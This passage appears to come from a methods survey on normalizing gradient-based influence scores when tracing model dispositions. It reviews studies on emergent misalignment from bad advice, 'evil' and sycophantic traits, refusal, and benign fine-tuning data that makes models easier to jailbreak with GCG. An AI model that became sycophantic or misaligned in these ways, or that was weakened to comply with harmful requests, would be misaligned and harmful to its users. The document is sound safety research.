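The flattery example had two prompts, with gradients (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −2), both of length 3. We now add a third prompt with gradient (24, 7, 0), which has length 25 and lies mostly along the first component, representing features that all chat prompts share. Document A, the flattering text, is (0.2, 1, 0), and document B, the norm outlier, is (6, 0.5, 0). The table shows each document's score averaged over the three prompts.

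| Documents | Prompts | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 5.4 | 53.8 | B |
| Unit length | Raw | 5.3 | 8.9 | B |
| Raw | Unit length | 0.65 | 3.52 | B |
| Unit length | Unit length | 0.63 | 0.59 | A |

With only the first two prompts, normalizing the documents was enough to put A ahead, by 2.16 to 1.16. Adding the third prompt reverses the order because it supplies 91% of B's total. Normalizing only the prompts doesn't put A ahead either, because B's gradient is still almost six times as long as A's. With all three prompts, A ranks higher only when both the document and prompt gradients have unit length.

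A's lead in the last row is small. B's cosine is 0.98 with the third prompt and 0.39 with each of the other two, while A's are 0.46 and 0.72. Scaling to unit length limits the third prompt to a third of the total weight, but that weight still goes mostly to the shared chat features. If the set contained a second prompt like the third, B would lead again, by 0.68 to 0.59. Per-prompt normalization limits the effect of any one prompt, but it can't correct for a feature that many prompts share. Control prompts or centering are used for that.

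### Standardizing each prompt's scores

Even when all gradients have unit length, some prompts can have systematically higher scores than others. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* describes this problem and a method for correcting it, BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection). The team used LESS, whose scores are based on cosines, to score a pool of reasoning-focused instruction data against 350 evaluation prompts, 50 from each of seven benchmarks. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each prompt.

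They then averaged each column over all training examples. The highest average for any prompt was about 0.001, but averages within IFEval, a test of instruction following, spanned over 0.0025, so some IFEval prompts had negative averages. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU had the highest average of any benchmark, although they resembled the training data less than the reasoning problems did.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of a prompt gradient's length, but the score still depends on the gradient's direction. A prompt whose gradient points in a direction most training examples share gets a high average cosine, and one whose gradient points along directions in which the examples vary a lot gets a wide spread of cosines. The BIDS team looked at answer length as a possible cause. In six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers went with higher average scores (a correlation of −0.77),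 but the correlation across individual prompts was only −0.08, so length explains little of the variation between prompts.

BIDS standardizes each column. If sᵢⱼ is the score of example i on prompt j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of column j, the new score is

zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

After normalization, an example two standard deviations above average for one prompt has the same score as one that is two standard deviations above average for another.

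When the scores for a disposition are averaged over prompts, subtracting μⱼ doesn't change the ranking of the documents, because it shifts every document's average by the same amount. The normalization therefore amounts to weighting each prompt by 1/σⱼ. The user can estimate each σⱼ from a sample of the documents and apply these weights when averaging the prompts' gradients, without storing a score for every document and prompt.

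Standardizing is also closely related to unit normalization after a curvature correction. Let R be the average of ggᵀ over the documents, used in place of H. The average squared score of the documents on a prompt is then

average of (qᵀR⁻¹g)² = qᵀR⁻¹RR⁻¹q = qᵀR⁻¹q = ‖R^(−1/2)q‖²

The root mean square of a prompt's raw scores is the length of its corrected gradient, so dividing the scores by this value gives the same result as scaling that gradient to length one. The two methods give different results when the average score is far from zero, when the document gradients have unit length, or when R comes from other data.

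### What the BIDS experiments support

The BIDS team selected 5%, 10% or 15% of the pool using several rules, fine-tuned a model on each selection, and averaged each model's results on the seven benchmarks.

| Selection rule | Llama-3-8B, 5% | 10% | 15% | Mistral-7B, 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Highest sum of scores over all prompts | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
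| Highest score on any one prompt | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| Highest standardized score on any one prompt | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

Standardizing improved the average in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. BIDS adds a second step that selects examples one at a time. For each candidate, it finds the prompt on which the candidate's standardized score most exceeds the average score of the examples already selected, then picks the candidate with the largest excess. This step added at most 0.9 points.

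These gains are modest, and they come from a different rule than the one used for dispositions. Both standardized rules keep an example's largest score across prompts. Without standardization, that score would usually come from a prompt with a high average or a wide spread. The sum over all prompts is the closest rule in the table to a disposition's averaged score. It did worse than random selection in five of the six comparisons, but the team didn't test a standardized version. The seven benchmarks also measure very different skills, whereas the prompts for a disposition should all measure the same thing.

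The results suggest that a prompt set with large scores is not necessarily more informative. When the team selected data with the rule from LESS, which takes the highest benchmark average, the selected examples most often scored highest on MMLU. Yet models trained on those selections did no better on MMLU than models trained on random data, and their accuracies were within half a point of each other at every budget.

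Bergson can also take the largest score over the prompts, an option named "nearest". This suits a search for documents that strongly affect at least one prompt, but it is a poor choice for tracing a disposition. In the flattery example with unit-length gradients, the largest cosine for the flattering text, A, is 0.72, below 0.98 for the outlier B and 0.83 for C, which is about the first prompt's topic.

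Standardizing has two weaknesses. It works within a column, so it can't change which document ranks highest for a prompt. If the document gradients are raw, B stays at the top of every column. Outliers also inflate σⱼ, which reduces the weight of the prompts they align with most. The BIDS team plotted five columns from each benchmark against a normal distribution, and nearly all of them matched it closely. This check is worth copying because a column with a few enormous scores will fail it. Dividing by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of the standard deviation makes the scale less sensitive to outliers.

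The other weakness of standardizing is that it gives a column of noise the same spread as a column of real differences. BIDS compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and this compression alone gives unrelated gradients cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.011. If a prompt's true cosines with the training documents vary by much less than that, standardizing mainly magnifies the compression error.

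### Adding up ranks or votes

Ranks discard the scale of the scores. Multiplying a prompt's gradient by 25 doesn't change the order of the documents for that prompt, so a sum of ranks gives each prompt the same influence on the result. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) propose two rank-based rules. They argue that in an average, a few large scores can overshadow the rest and scores of opposite sign can cancel.

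Their Rank rule counts, for each prompt, the documents with a lower score than the one in question, and adds up the counts:

Rank(i) = Σⱼ (number of documents with a lower score than i on prompt j)

Their Vote rule looks only at one end of each list. Vitel and Chhabra wanted to find harmful training examples, so each prompt gives k votes to the document with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. To find documents that support a disposition, one would count from the top:

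Vote(i) = Σⱼ max(k − number of documents with a higher score than i on prompt j, 0)

Both rules use scores computed separately for each layer of the model and sum over layers as well as prompts. They exclude prompts that the model answered incorrectly. The equivalent for a disposition might be to exclude prompts on which the model doesn't show the behavior, although those are sometimes the prompts of interest.

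Here is how standardizing and ranking treat documents A and B in the three-prompt example, with C as the third document in each list. Three documents are too few for a meaningful standard deviation, but the order shows what each rule can fix.

| Rule | Document gradients | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standardized score | Raw | −0.42 | 1.12 |
| Average standardized score | Unit length | 0.35 | 0.07 |
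| Sum of ranks (3 for the highest score) | Raw | 5 | 9 |
| Sum of ranks (3 for the highest score) | Unit length | 7 | 6 |

Both rules replace per-prompt normalization, and neither replaces normalizing the documents.

Vitel and Chhabra tested the rules on eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE benchmark. They added noise to the training data, fine-tuned a model on it, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest combined scores, and retrained, using ten random seeds per configuration. On Mistral 7B, voting gave higher accuracy than averaging on most datasets and layers when the scores came from plain inner products (TracIn) or from DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. DataInf scores from the first eight layers beat other configurations in 84% of paired comparisons when combined by voting and in 69% when averaged.

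But voting made results worse when the scores were cosines. A cosine already limits how much any prompt or document can contribute, so voting may have removed little dominance while still discarding the information in the sizes of the scores. Someone who already normalizes both prompt and document gradients therefore has little reason to switch to votes. The experiment also changes three things at once: how prompts are combined, how layers are combined, and which prompts are included. The gains for TracIn and DataInf therefore can't be credited to the change in how prompts are combined alone.

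The result also depends on k. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn and DataInf found the most mislabelled examples with k between 10 and 50, while cosine scores did relatively badly near 50 and best at larger values. A small k is risky when tracing a disposition because it can exclude documents with broad, moderate influence, which are what a researcher wants to find. With k = 50, a document that ranks 60th out of 64,000 on every one of 300 prompts gets no votes, while a document that ranks first on one prompt and near the middle on the rest gets 50. In the flattery example, k = 1 gives A, B and C one vote each when all gradients have unit length.

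Summing full ranks avoids the cutoff but gives too much weight to the middle of each list. Most documents score close to zero on any prompt, and small random differences can move them thousands of places. At the top, a document that scores ten times as high as the next one ranks only one place above it. Both rules also require a separate score for each document on each prompt, because they need each prompt's full ranking.

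### Dividing by the information in the completion

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* needed to compare scores between completions of different lengths, such as a one-sentence fact and a worked calculation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* divides each score by the information content of the completion y given the prompt x, which is its negative log-probability:

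normalized score = qᵀH⁻¹g / I(y),  with I(y) = −log p(y | x)

I(y) is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A raw influence score of 1 predicts that the log-probability of the whole completion rises by 1, so the normalized score is the predicted rise per nat of information in the completion.

This makes the units comparable, but it does not give the prompts equal weight. The table below shows the factor that multiplies the log-odds gradient for a one-token completion. The last column shows the factor when the measured quantity is the token's probability instead of its log-probability.

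| Probability of the token | Log-probability | Log-probability divided by information | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.000001 |

With the plain log-probability, surprising completions get the most weight. Dividing by the information reverses this, giving the most weight to completions the model already expects. Measuring the probability itself favors prompts on which the model is undecided, which matches a rate such as the share of refusals fairly well, but it works only for very short answers because the probability of any one paragraph is close to zero.

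The weight of a longer completion depends on how its tokens' gradients add up. If each token carries about the same number of nats, dividing by the information is equivalent to averaging the loss over tokens. If the tokens' gradients also point in mostly unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows with the square root of the length, while the information grows in proportion to the length. A completion with 100 times as many tokens then has a tenth of the weight.

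This complicates one of the study's conclusions. The study compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones and found that the documents' total influence per nat was usually lower for the mathematical questions. It concluded that the models rely less on each individual document when they reason. But the completions for the mathematical questions included the full working, so they were probably longer, and part of the difference may come from the square-root effect. Comparing questions by qᵀH⁻¹g divided by the length of the corrected prompt gradient would be a useful second check.

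The study did not average the normalized scores into a single ranking. For any one prompt, dividing by the information scales every document's score by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. The team therefore also divided the scores by the document gradient norm when they wanted to read the top documents for each question, to filter out some of the noise.

### Centering the grades within each question

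When a judge model grades sampled answers, the grades themselves determine how long each question's gradient is. With the centered grades of Paulo and colleagues as weights, the gradient for question j is

qⱼ = Σₖ (r̄ⱼ − rⱼₖ) ∇L(yⱼₖ)

Here rⱼₖ is the grade of answer k, r̄ⱼ is the mean grade for the question, and ∇L(yⱼₖ) is the gradient of the summed loss on the answer.

Centering corrects for a judge that is stricter on some questions than others, because adding the same number to every grade for a question doesn't change the weights. Without centering, ten answers that all received a 9 would contribute 90 times the gradient component they share, and a question on which the model behaved perfectly could dominate the average.

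It does not give questions equal weight, though. Write each answer's gradient as a part that all answers to the question share plus an unrelated part with typical length s. Centering cancels the shared part, which leaves

typical ‖qⱼ‖ = s × √(Σₖ (r̄ⱼ − rⱼₖ)²)

The length is proportional to the spread of the grades. Suppose that for one question, five answers get a 9 and five get a 1. The weights are −4 and 4, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 12.6. For another question, nine answers get a 9 and one gets an 8, so the square root is 0.95. The question with mixed behavior counts 13 times as much as the one where the judge graded a single answer one point lower.

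Unequal lengths are useful here, and unit normalization would remove them. It would give the question with nine 9s and an 8 as much weight as the one with a real contrast between good and bad answers. This would affect nearly every question that the model always answers well. Paulo and colleagues compute each grade as a weighted average over the digits the judge is likely to output, so two answers seldom get exactly the same grade, and normalization would magnify the small differences between them.

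GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind this kind of loss, divides the centered grades by their standard deviation, which has much the same effect. Bergson uses Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division. For graded answers, a reasonable approach is to center the grades, keep the differences in spread, and drop or limit any question whose gradient is still much longer than the others'. Paulo and colleagues compare the resulting gradient with each training example's gradient by cosine similarity, which separately accounts for the lengths of the training gradients.

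### The cost of equal weights

Giving prompts equal weight helps when some gradients are long for irrelevant reasons, but it hurts when short gradients are short because they contain little information. Suppose five of ten prompts have gradients with a component of length 1 in the direction of the disposition and unrelated noise of length 1, while the other five contain only noise of length 0.1. In the plain average, the disposition component has length 0.5 and the noise about 0.22, a ratio of 2.2. After scaling each prompt gradient to length one, the lengths are 0.35 and 0.27, and the ratio falls to 1.3 because the five uninformative prompts now supply two thirds of the squared noise.

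If the noise is independent between prompts, the best weight for a prompt is the size of its disposition component divided by the squared size of its noise. When prompt gradients differ in length but contain the same proportion of signal, this weight is proportional to 1/‖qⱼ‖, which is equivalent to scaling each gradient to unit length and weighting them equally. No fixed rule is best when the proportion varies, and one cannot measure the disposition component directly.

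A compromise is to divide each prompt gradient by the larger of its own length and the median length. This shortens the long gradients without lengthening the short ones. In the ten-prompt example it restores the ratio to 2.2. In the flattery example the median length is 3, so all three prompts end up with unit length and A still ranks first. The argument for this cap rests only on arithmetic, and none of the experiments above tested it.

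The cap has a drawback when the model already shows the disposition strongly. If a model refuses a harmful request almost every time, with the same words, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero, even though the prompt may represent the disposition well. Unit normalization would restore the prompt's weight in the average, but it would also amplify any rounding error, which is large relative to a gradient that small. For this situation, Bergson offers label smoothing, which changes the loss slightly so that very confident predictions don't have near-zero gradients. The log-odds gradient, which drops the factor (1 − p), also keeps these prompts in the average.

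The length of ū, the average of the unit-length prompt gradients, indicates how much the prompts have in common. If the average cosine between pairs of prompts is c, then

‖ū‖² = 1/M + (1 − 1/M)c

‖ū‖ is about 0.06 for 300 unrelated gradients and 0.76 in the three-prompt example, where the average cosine is 0.37. A value close to 1/√M means that the prompts' gradients don't share a direction, so the averaged ranking is mostly noise however the prompts are weighted. A high value is less conclusive, because a shared chat format also aligns the gradients. For this reason, it is worth computing ‖ū‖ for control prompts and the cosine between the two averages.

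Comparing each prompt's unit gradient with the average of the others can identify problematic prompts. A prompt with a cosine near zero adds noise, and one with a clearly negative cosine may have a wrong sign or a target answer that doesn't show the behavior. It is better to read a prompt and its answer before dropping it, because removing prompts only for their low cosines would make the disposition look more consistent than it is. Ranking the documents again without the prompt shows how much of the top list depended on it.

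## Evidence from misalignment, sycophancy, refusal and expressed confidence

Most of the evidence that normalization improves a ranking comes from image classifiers, factual prompts and benchmark questions. There is less evidence for dispositions, because researchers have mostly used only one kind of score. Paulo and colleagues used cosines to trace harmful answers to bad advice, while Kowal and colleagues used raw influence for "evil" behavior and sycophancy. Habibi and colleagues tried dividing by the gradient norm when they studied refusal, but rejected it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) searched a large instruction-tuning set for examples that make models easier to jailbreak. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) studied which documents shape the confidence a model states in its answers.

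| Study | Disposition | Document gradients | Prompt gradients | Normalization varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Harmful answers on general topics | Unit length for the plain gradient score, unstated for EK-FAC | Combined into one gradient, weighted by centered grades | Not as a separate test |
| Kowal and colleagues | "Evil" answers, sycophancy | Raw | Raw, averaged over the answers that show the trait most | No |
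| Habibi and colleagues | Refusal | Raw, one training step per document | Replaced by a model fitted to thousands of prompts | Yes, with one correlation reported |
| Reddy and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Raw | Raw, averaged within clusters of unsafe answers | No |
| Xia and colleagues | Stated confidence | Unit length | Unit length | No |

### Cosine scores on bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 question-answer pairs from one dataset, then asked it their 44 general questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge model graded it below 3 out of 9. After training on the career advice, about 45% of the answers were misaligned.

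To test their ranking, they removed 20% of the training pairs and fine-tuned again, with 12 runs for each condition. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful a text is without using the model's gradients.

| Pairs removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
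| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores clearly contain information about the disposition, even in the middle of the ranking. When the team sorted the pairs by score into ten bins and trained a separate model on each, the misalignment rate rose unevenly across the bins, from about 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth of the data to about 20 points above it.

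The experiment provides less evidence about normalization. Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC influence with the plain gradient cosine and found that EK-FAC did only slightly better across the three datasets. They do not state whether they also scaled the EK-FAC scores by the length of the document gradient. If they did not, the small difference suggests that gradient length hardly mattered for these data, whereas if they did, the comparison tests only the effect of the curvature matrix.

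This dataset probably has few gradient-norm outliers. The paper prints ten of the highest-scoring and ten of the lowest-scoring career answers, and all twenty have between 27 and 70 words. Under the token model from *LESS*, with an averaged loss, the gradient norm of a 27-word answer is at most 1.6 times that of a 70-word answer. Outliers are much more likely in a web corpus, where one passage can be hundreds of times as long as another. Paulo and colleagues also tried removing pairs by length and by training loss, and neither changed misalignment much more than random removal did. A ranking that mostly followed length or loss would therefore have failed their test, but they did not test a ranking by gradient norm.

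The results also seem to have been stable across prompts. Rankings built from 22 or 36 of the 44 questions predicted misalignment about as well as rankings built from all 44. If one question with a very long gradient had determined the ranking, dropping half the questions would probably have changed the result, unless that question stayed in. Rankings built only from questions about the model's worldview also predicted harmful answers to questions about safety.

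Scores computed from models that differed only in their random seed had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. So if a raw and a normalized ranking of the same documents correlate at 0.8, they differ no more than rankings from two training runs with different seeds. Correlations between different models were much lower, although the team used the cosine throughout. They were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and negative for some pairs of models on the other two datasets.

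A ranking can match the labels well and still predict effects badly. On an even mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard scored a random bad example above a random good one with probability 0.9998 (the AUC), compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%. Paulo and colleagues conclude that some bad advice matters much more than other bad advice, a difference that good/bad labels don't capture.

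### The comparison on refusal

Of the teams in the table, only Habibi and colleagues report results for a disposition both with and without score normalization. They first fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 features of the language model's internal state. Its weights W give a readable summary of when the language model refuses. For each training pair, they then took one gradient step, measured the resulting change ΔW in these weights, and used the inner product of ΔW and W as the influence score.

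They scored 200 pairs. In half of them the assistant refuses a harmful request, and in the other half it answers a harmless one. They expected one group to score higher than the other, but dividing each score by the pair's gradient norm reversed the expected order. The normalized scores correlated at −0.80 with the raw ones, so they kept the raw scores. The paper covers this in one sentence and reports no retraining with the normalized scores.

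A correlation of −0.80 between the raw and normalized scores is surprising, because dividing by a positive number never changes a score's sign. If the raw scores had been spread evenly around zero, the positive ones would have stayed above the negative ones, and the correlation would have been positive. So most of the scores probably had the same sign, and they must have grown more slowly than the gradient norm. For example, if the score grows with the square root of the norm, a pair whose gradient is four times as long gets twice the raw score and half the normalized score, so the two rankings are exact opposites.

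This suggests that the raw ranking mostly followed gradient length. That explanation also fits the paper's result for one of the 75 features, which responds to questions about religious and ethnic groups. Its weight shifted toward refusal after a step on any of the 200 pairs, including the harmless ones. If training on almost anything moves the weights the same way, the size of the step determines the ranking. The refusals may have had longer gradients because the team put "I can't provide this." in front of each one, and the model gave that opening a low probability.

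None of this proves that the raw score was the wrong choice, because a refusal with a long gradient may change the model more than a harmless answer with a short one. The reversal doesn't show that normalization was wrong either. The team judged the two versions by whether they put the labels in the expected order, and the experiment on bad advice shows that this can be a poor guide to the effect of training. The expected order is also hard to define for this score. The score is positive when a training step strengthens the linear model's existing weights, and most of the largest weights predict compliance, so a high score doesn't simply mean more refusal.

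To find which of the 75 features a training pair affected most, Habibi and colleagues sometimes standardized each feature's changes over all 200 pairs, which is the same operation as standardizing each prompt's scores. Their tables show the effect clearly. One pair contains a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog.

| Feature | Change in weight | Standard deviations above the average pair |
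|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | 0.298 | 2.88 |
| Trivia and everyday productivity | 0.944 | 1.78 |

The trivia feature ranks first by raw change among the ten features the paper lists for this pair. After standardizing, the violent-scene feature ranks first, which makes much more sense for this request.

For another pair, in which the assistant refuses a question about sexual anatomy, the paper ranks features by raw change. The feature that changed most represents ordinary requests for information, and Habibi and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair may teach the model to be less informative in general. But the change was only 0.46 standard deviations above the average change for that feature, so a typical pair in the set moves it almost as much. The feature ranks first for much the same reason that a document with an unusually large gradient norm does, because its values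 are large whatever it is compared with.

The team also retrained the model after removing pairs. Fine-tuning on all 200 pairs gave an accuracy of 0.795 on 200 test prompts, half of them harmful prompts the model should refuse and half harmless ones it should answer. Removing 86 pairs that the raw score had flagged as working against their label left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 0.800. Removing 34 refusals that people had flagged after reading the affected features raised it to 0.840. However, removing any third of the refusals would probably make the model refuse fewer harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a control with random removal and that they used only one seed.

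### Changing the prompt gradient and leaving the documents alone

Kowal and colleagues tried to get better rankings by changing what the score measures. Ordinary influence functions use the log-probability of an answer. Their method, Concept Influence, instead uses how strongly the model's activations on a test answer point along v, a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". The document's side of the formula, H⁻¹g, is the same in both, and neither score divides by the length of any gradient.

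The two methods therefore share the factor ‖H^(−1/2)g‖ for each document, so a document for which this norm is unusually large has an advantage under both. Any difference between their rankings comes from the direction of the prompt gradient.

They tested the methods on four datasets that were half benign and half harmful: biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture, they collected its answers to test questions and had a judge model score them for the trait. They built the prompt gradient from the answers that showed the trait most. Whether they used only the top answer or averaged the top five made little difference.

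Removing the highest-scoring data reduced the "evil" trait on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on each. Training only on the most influential 10% to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on the full mixture. For example, the full insecure-code mixture gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected part gave a score about ten times as high. For sycophancy, Concept Influence also beat ordinary influence on every dataset, but a simpler method did best on the opinions and medical data. That method measures how far the activations for the training answer differ, along v, from those for the answer the model would have given anyway. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, and the team suggests that this comparison picks out the data that would increase the trait.

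Kowal and colleagues also looked at which topics the influential documents shared. They grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into more readable parts, and added up the influence of the documents in each group. The test answer was violent advice about revenge, with passing remarks about identity checks and free speech law. The top groups for ordinary influence included "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences", while those for Concept Influence included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

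Kowal and colleagues attribute the odd topics to ordinary influence following incidental content in the answer. That could explain the legal terms, but it is less clear why tax relief or food should appear. Large gradients are another possible cause. The totals add raw scores, so a group with one document that scores 50 ranks above a group with forty documents that score 1 each. Summing cosines instead would show whether a few large-gradient documents account for the odd topics, but they don't report this check.

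They also point out that the top group's total under Concept Influence was almost 2,000 times that of the top group under ordinary influence. This ratio has no clear meaning, because one score predicts a change in activation and the other a change in log-probability. Multiplying v by ten would multiply the Concept Influence total by ten without changing the ranking.

The last experiment used real conversations that volunteers wrote to train assistants. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but it also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest method, which takes the inner product of a document's activations with v, gave the best result. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that this method rated safest gave the same conversation score of 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. The method doesn't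 use document gradients, so gradient outliers cannot affect it. This may have helped on varied data like this, but activation length can also affect the inner product, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Raw scores for data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looks for the examples responsible. It tests only four chat models, from the Llama and Gemma families, whose unaligned base models were already available, so that the method would give attackers nothing new.

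Reddy and colleagues summarize the method and its results. The score of a training example is

⟨g, g_harm⟩ − ⟨g, g_safe⟩

where g_harm is the average gradient of harmful answers and g_safe is the average gradient of refusals to the same requests. The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each answer. After fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring benign examples, attacks on the model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random ones. The selected examples contained nothing harmful. An unusually large share were lists, bullet points and math questions.

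Cutting every answer to ten tokens removes most of the differences in gradient length that come from document length. It also makes the score depend on the opening tokens, which tend to have large gradients. Subtracting g_safe, like subtracting a control score, cancels the shared language and topic but not formatting that only the harmful answers have. Answers to requests for instructions often start with a numbered list and refusals seldom do, so a benign list may score high because of its format. This is an inference, though it would fit the finding by Kim and colleagues that gradients align by answer format. The format may also be a real cause here, since training on the selected examples did weaken the models.

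Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, an instruction-tuning set with 939,343 examples. They compressed each gradient to 64 numbers per layer and used only the last four blocks of a small model, which let them process the whole set in about an hour on eight GPUs. They grouped 43,469 unsafe target answers into clusters, scored each training example by the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient of the closest cluster, and removed the 20% with the highest scores. They then fine-tuned several models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which automatically searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

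| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Removed by a judge model | Removed by He and colleagues' score | Removed by Reddy and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2, 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

A raw inner product, without a curvature matrix, can find data that matter for a disposition. Both gradient scores in the table use inner products but have different targets, so comparing them does not test normalization. The comparison does show that subtracting the gradient of safe answers does not always improve the ranking.

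Reddy and colleagues mention that dividing by both norms would make their scoring equivalent to clustering by cosine, but they define the removal score without the division. They did use a cosine score on math problems to choose how many layers to use. They don't report how a cosine score would have changed the removal list.

Ranking documents by their closest cluster has the same weakness as ranking them by their largest score over the prompts. An outlier that scores 40 on one cluster and −40 on another averages zero, but the 40 may put it at the top of the ranking.

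Some of the removed examples look odd, including a one-sentence refusal of a request for illegal pornography ("I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request.") and an exchange in which the user types "hi" and the assistant offers to help. The refusal is the opposite of the behavior the search was meant to find, and a longer refusal of a request about dogfighting stayed in the dataset. The short refusal may have been removed because it shares a harmful topic with the target answers, or because short texts tend to have large gradients if the loss is averaged over tokens. The greeting is less likely to be a large-gradient outlier, since the model probably predicts it well.

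In six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3, the removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the kept ones. They were about the same length in four parts and 11% longer in one. Reddy and colleagues reasonably conclude that their filter does more than pick short examples. But they don't report gradient norms, so we don't know how much the norm contributed in the six parts where the removed examples were shorter.

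English conversations were also removed more often than conversations in other languages, at 1.46 times the rate in one part of the data and 1.73 times in another. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on other languages can weaken safety, so the team suggests that Tulu 3 may be unusually clean. A simpler explanation is that the unsafe target answers are in English, so the gradient of every English document shares a component with theirs, which scaling the gradients to length one would not remove.

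In a separate experiment, the team tested whether gradients connect insecure code with the broadly harmful answers that training on it can cause. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their average gradient similarity to harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on the insecure ones. The AUC for separating the two kinds of code was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model. When they used the Qwen model's gradients to score the code against the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually ranked higher.

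An AUC that far below 0.5 means the score still separates the two kinds of code, but in the wrong direction. This reversal would occur if one kind of code had larger gradients and the new targets flipped the sign of a component that all the code shares. Cosines for the same pairs would help test this explanation. Reddy and colleagues conclude more generally that the result depends on which model computes the gradients.

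### Cosine scores for stated confidence

Xia and colleagues asked models 4,817 questions from five benchmarks, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They wanted to know whether the stated confidence depends more on training documents about the question's subject or on documents that only discuss confidence. For each question, they ran a keyword search for ten documents of each kind, separately in the pretraining and fine-tuning data. They then computed the cosine between each document's gradient and the gradient of the test exchange. They chose the cosine over the inner product to reduce the effect of gradient length, but did not compare the two.

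To compute their summary statistic, they pair every subject document with every confidence document, then divide the number of pairs in which the subject document scores higher by the number in which the confidence document does. A ratio above 1 means that the subject document scores higher more often.

| Model | Ratio | Ratio without the stated confidence in the test text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
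| OLMo 2, 7B | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo, 7B | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the 13B model's confidence may imitate the way people talk about certainty. Using cosine similarity keeps long documents from scoring higher in most of their comparisons, which could distort this result. Normalizing the prompt's gradient makes no difference, because the ratio only compares documents for the same question. Every question also contributes the same number of comparisons, so no single question can dominate the result.

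The last column of the table shows that leaving the stated confidence out of the measured text hardly changes the result, even though this is the behavior Xia and colleagues set out to trace. They read the small differences as a sign that the method is robust. But the loss also covers the question, the answer and the request for a probability, which probably supply most of the gradient, so the ratio may reflect which documents resemble the whole exchange. Computing the loss only on the stated probability would be a better test, and no normalization can replace it.

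They also use only the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, and documents match on this gradient when they share words with the test text. The keyword search had already picked documents for shared words, so the score may partly measure the same thing.

The result also depends on how the scores are summarized. For more than half of the questions, the most influential document for the 13B model was a pretraining document about confidence. Yet the ten subject documents had a higher average score than the ten confidence documents. Xia and colleagues warn that looking only at the most influential example can be misleading. They did not retrain any model, so neither summary can be checked against a measured effect.

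### What carries over from tracing facts

The strongest empirical evidence for unit normalization still comes from Chang and colleagues' work on facts. The problem that normalization addresses also exists for dispositions, because a document's gradient norm is a factor in its raw score whatever the prompts measure.

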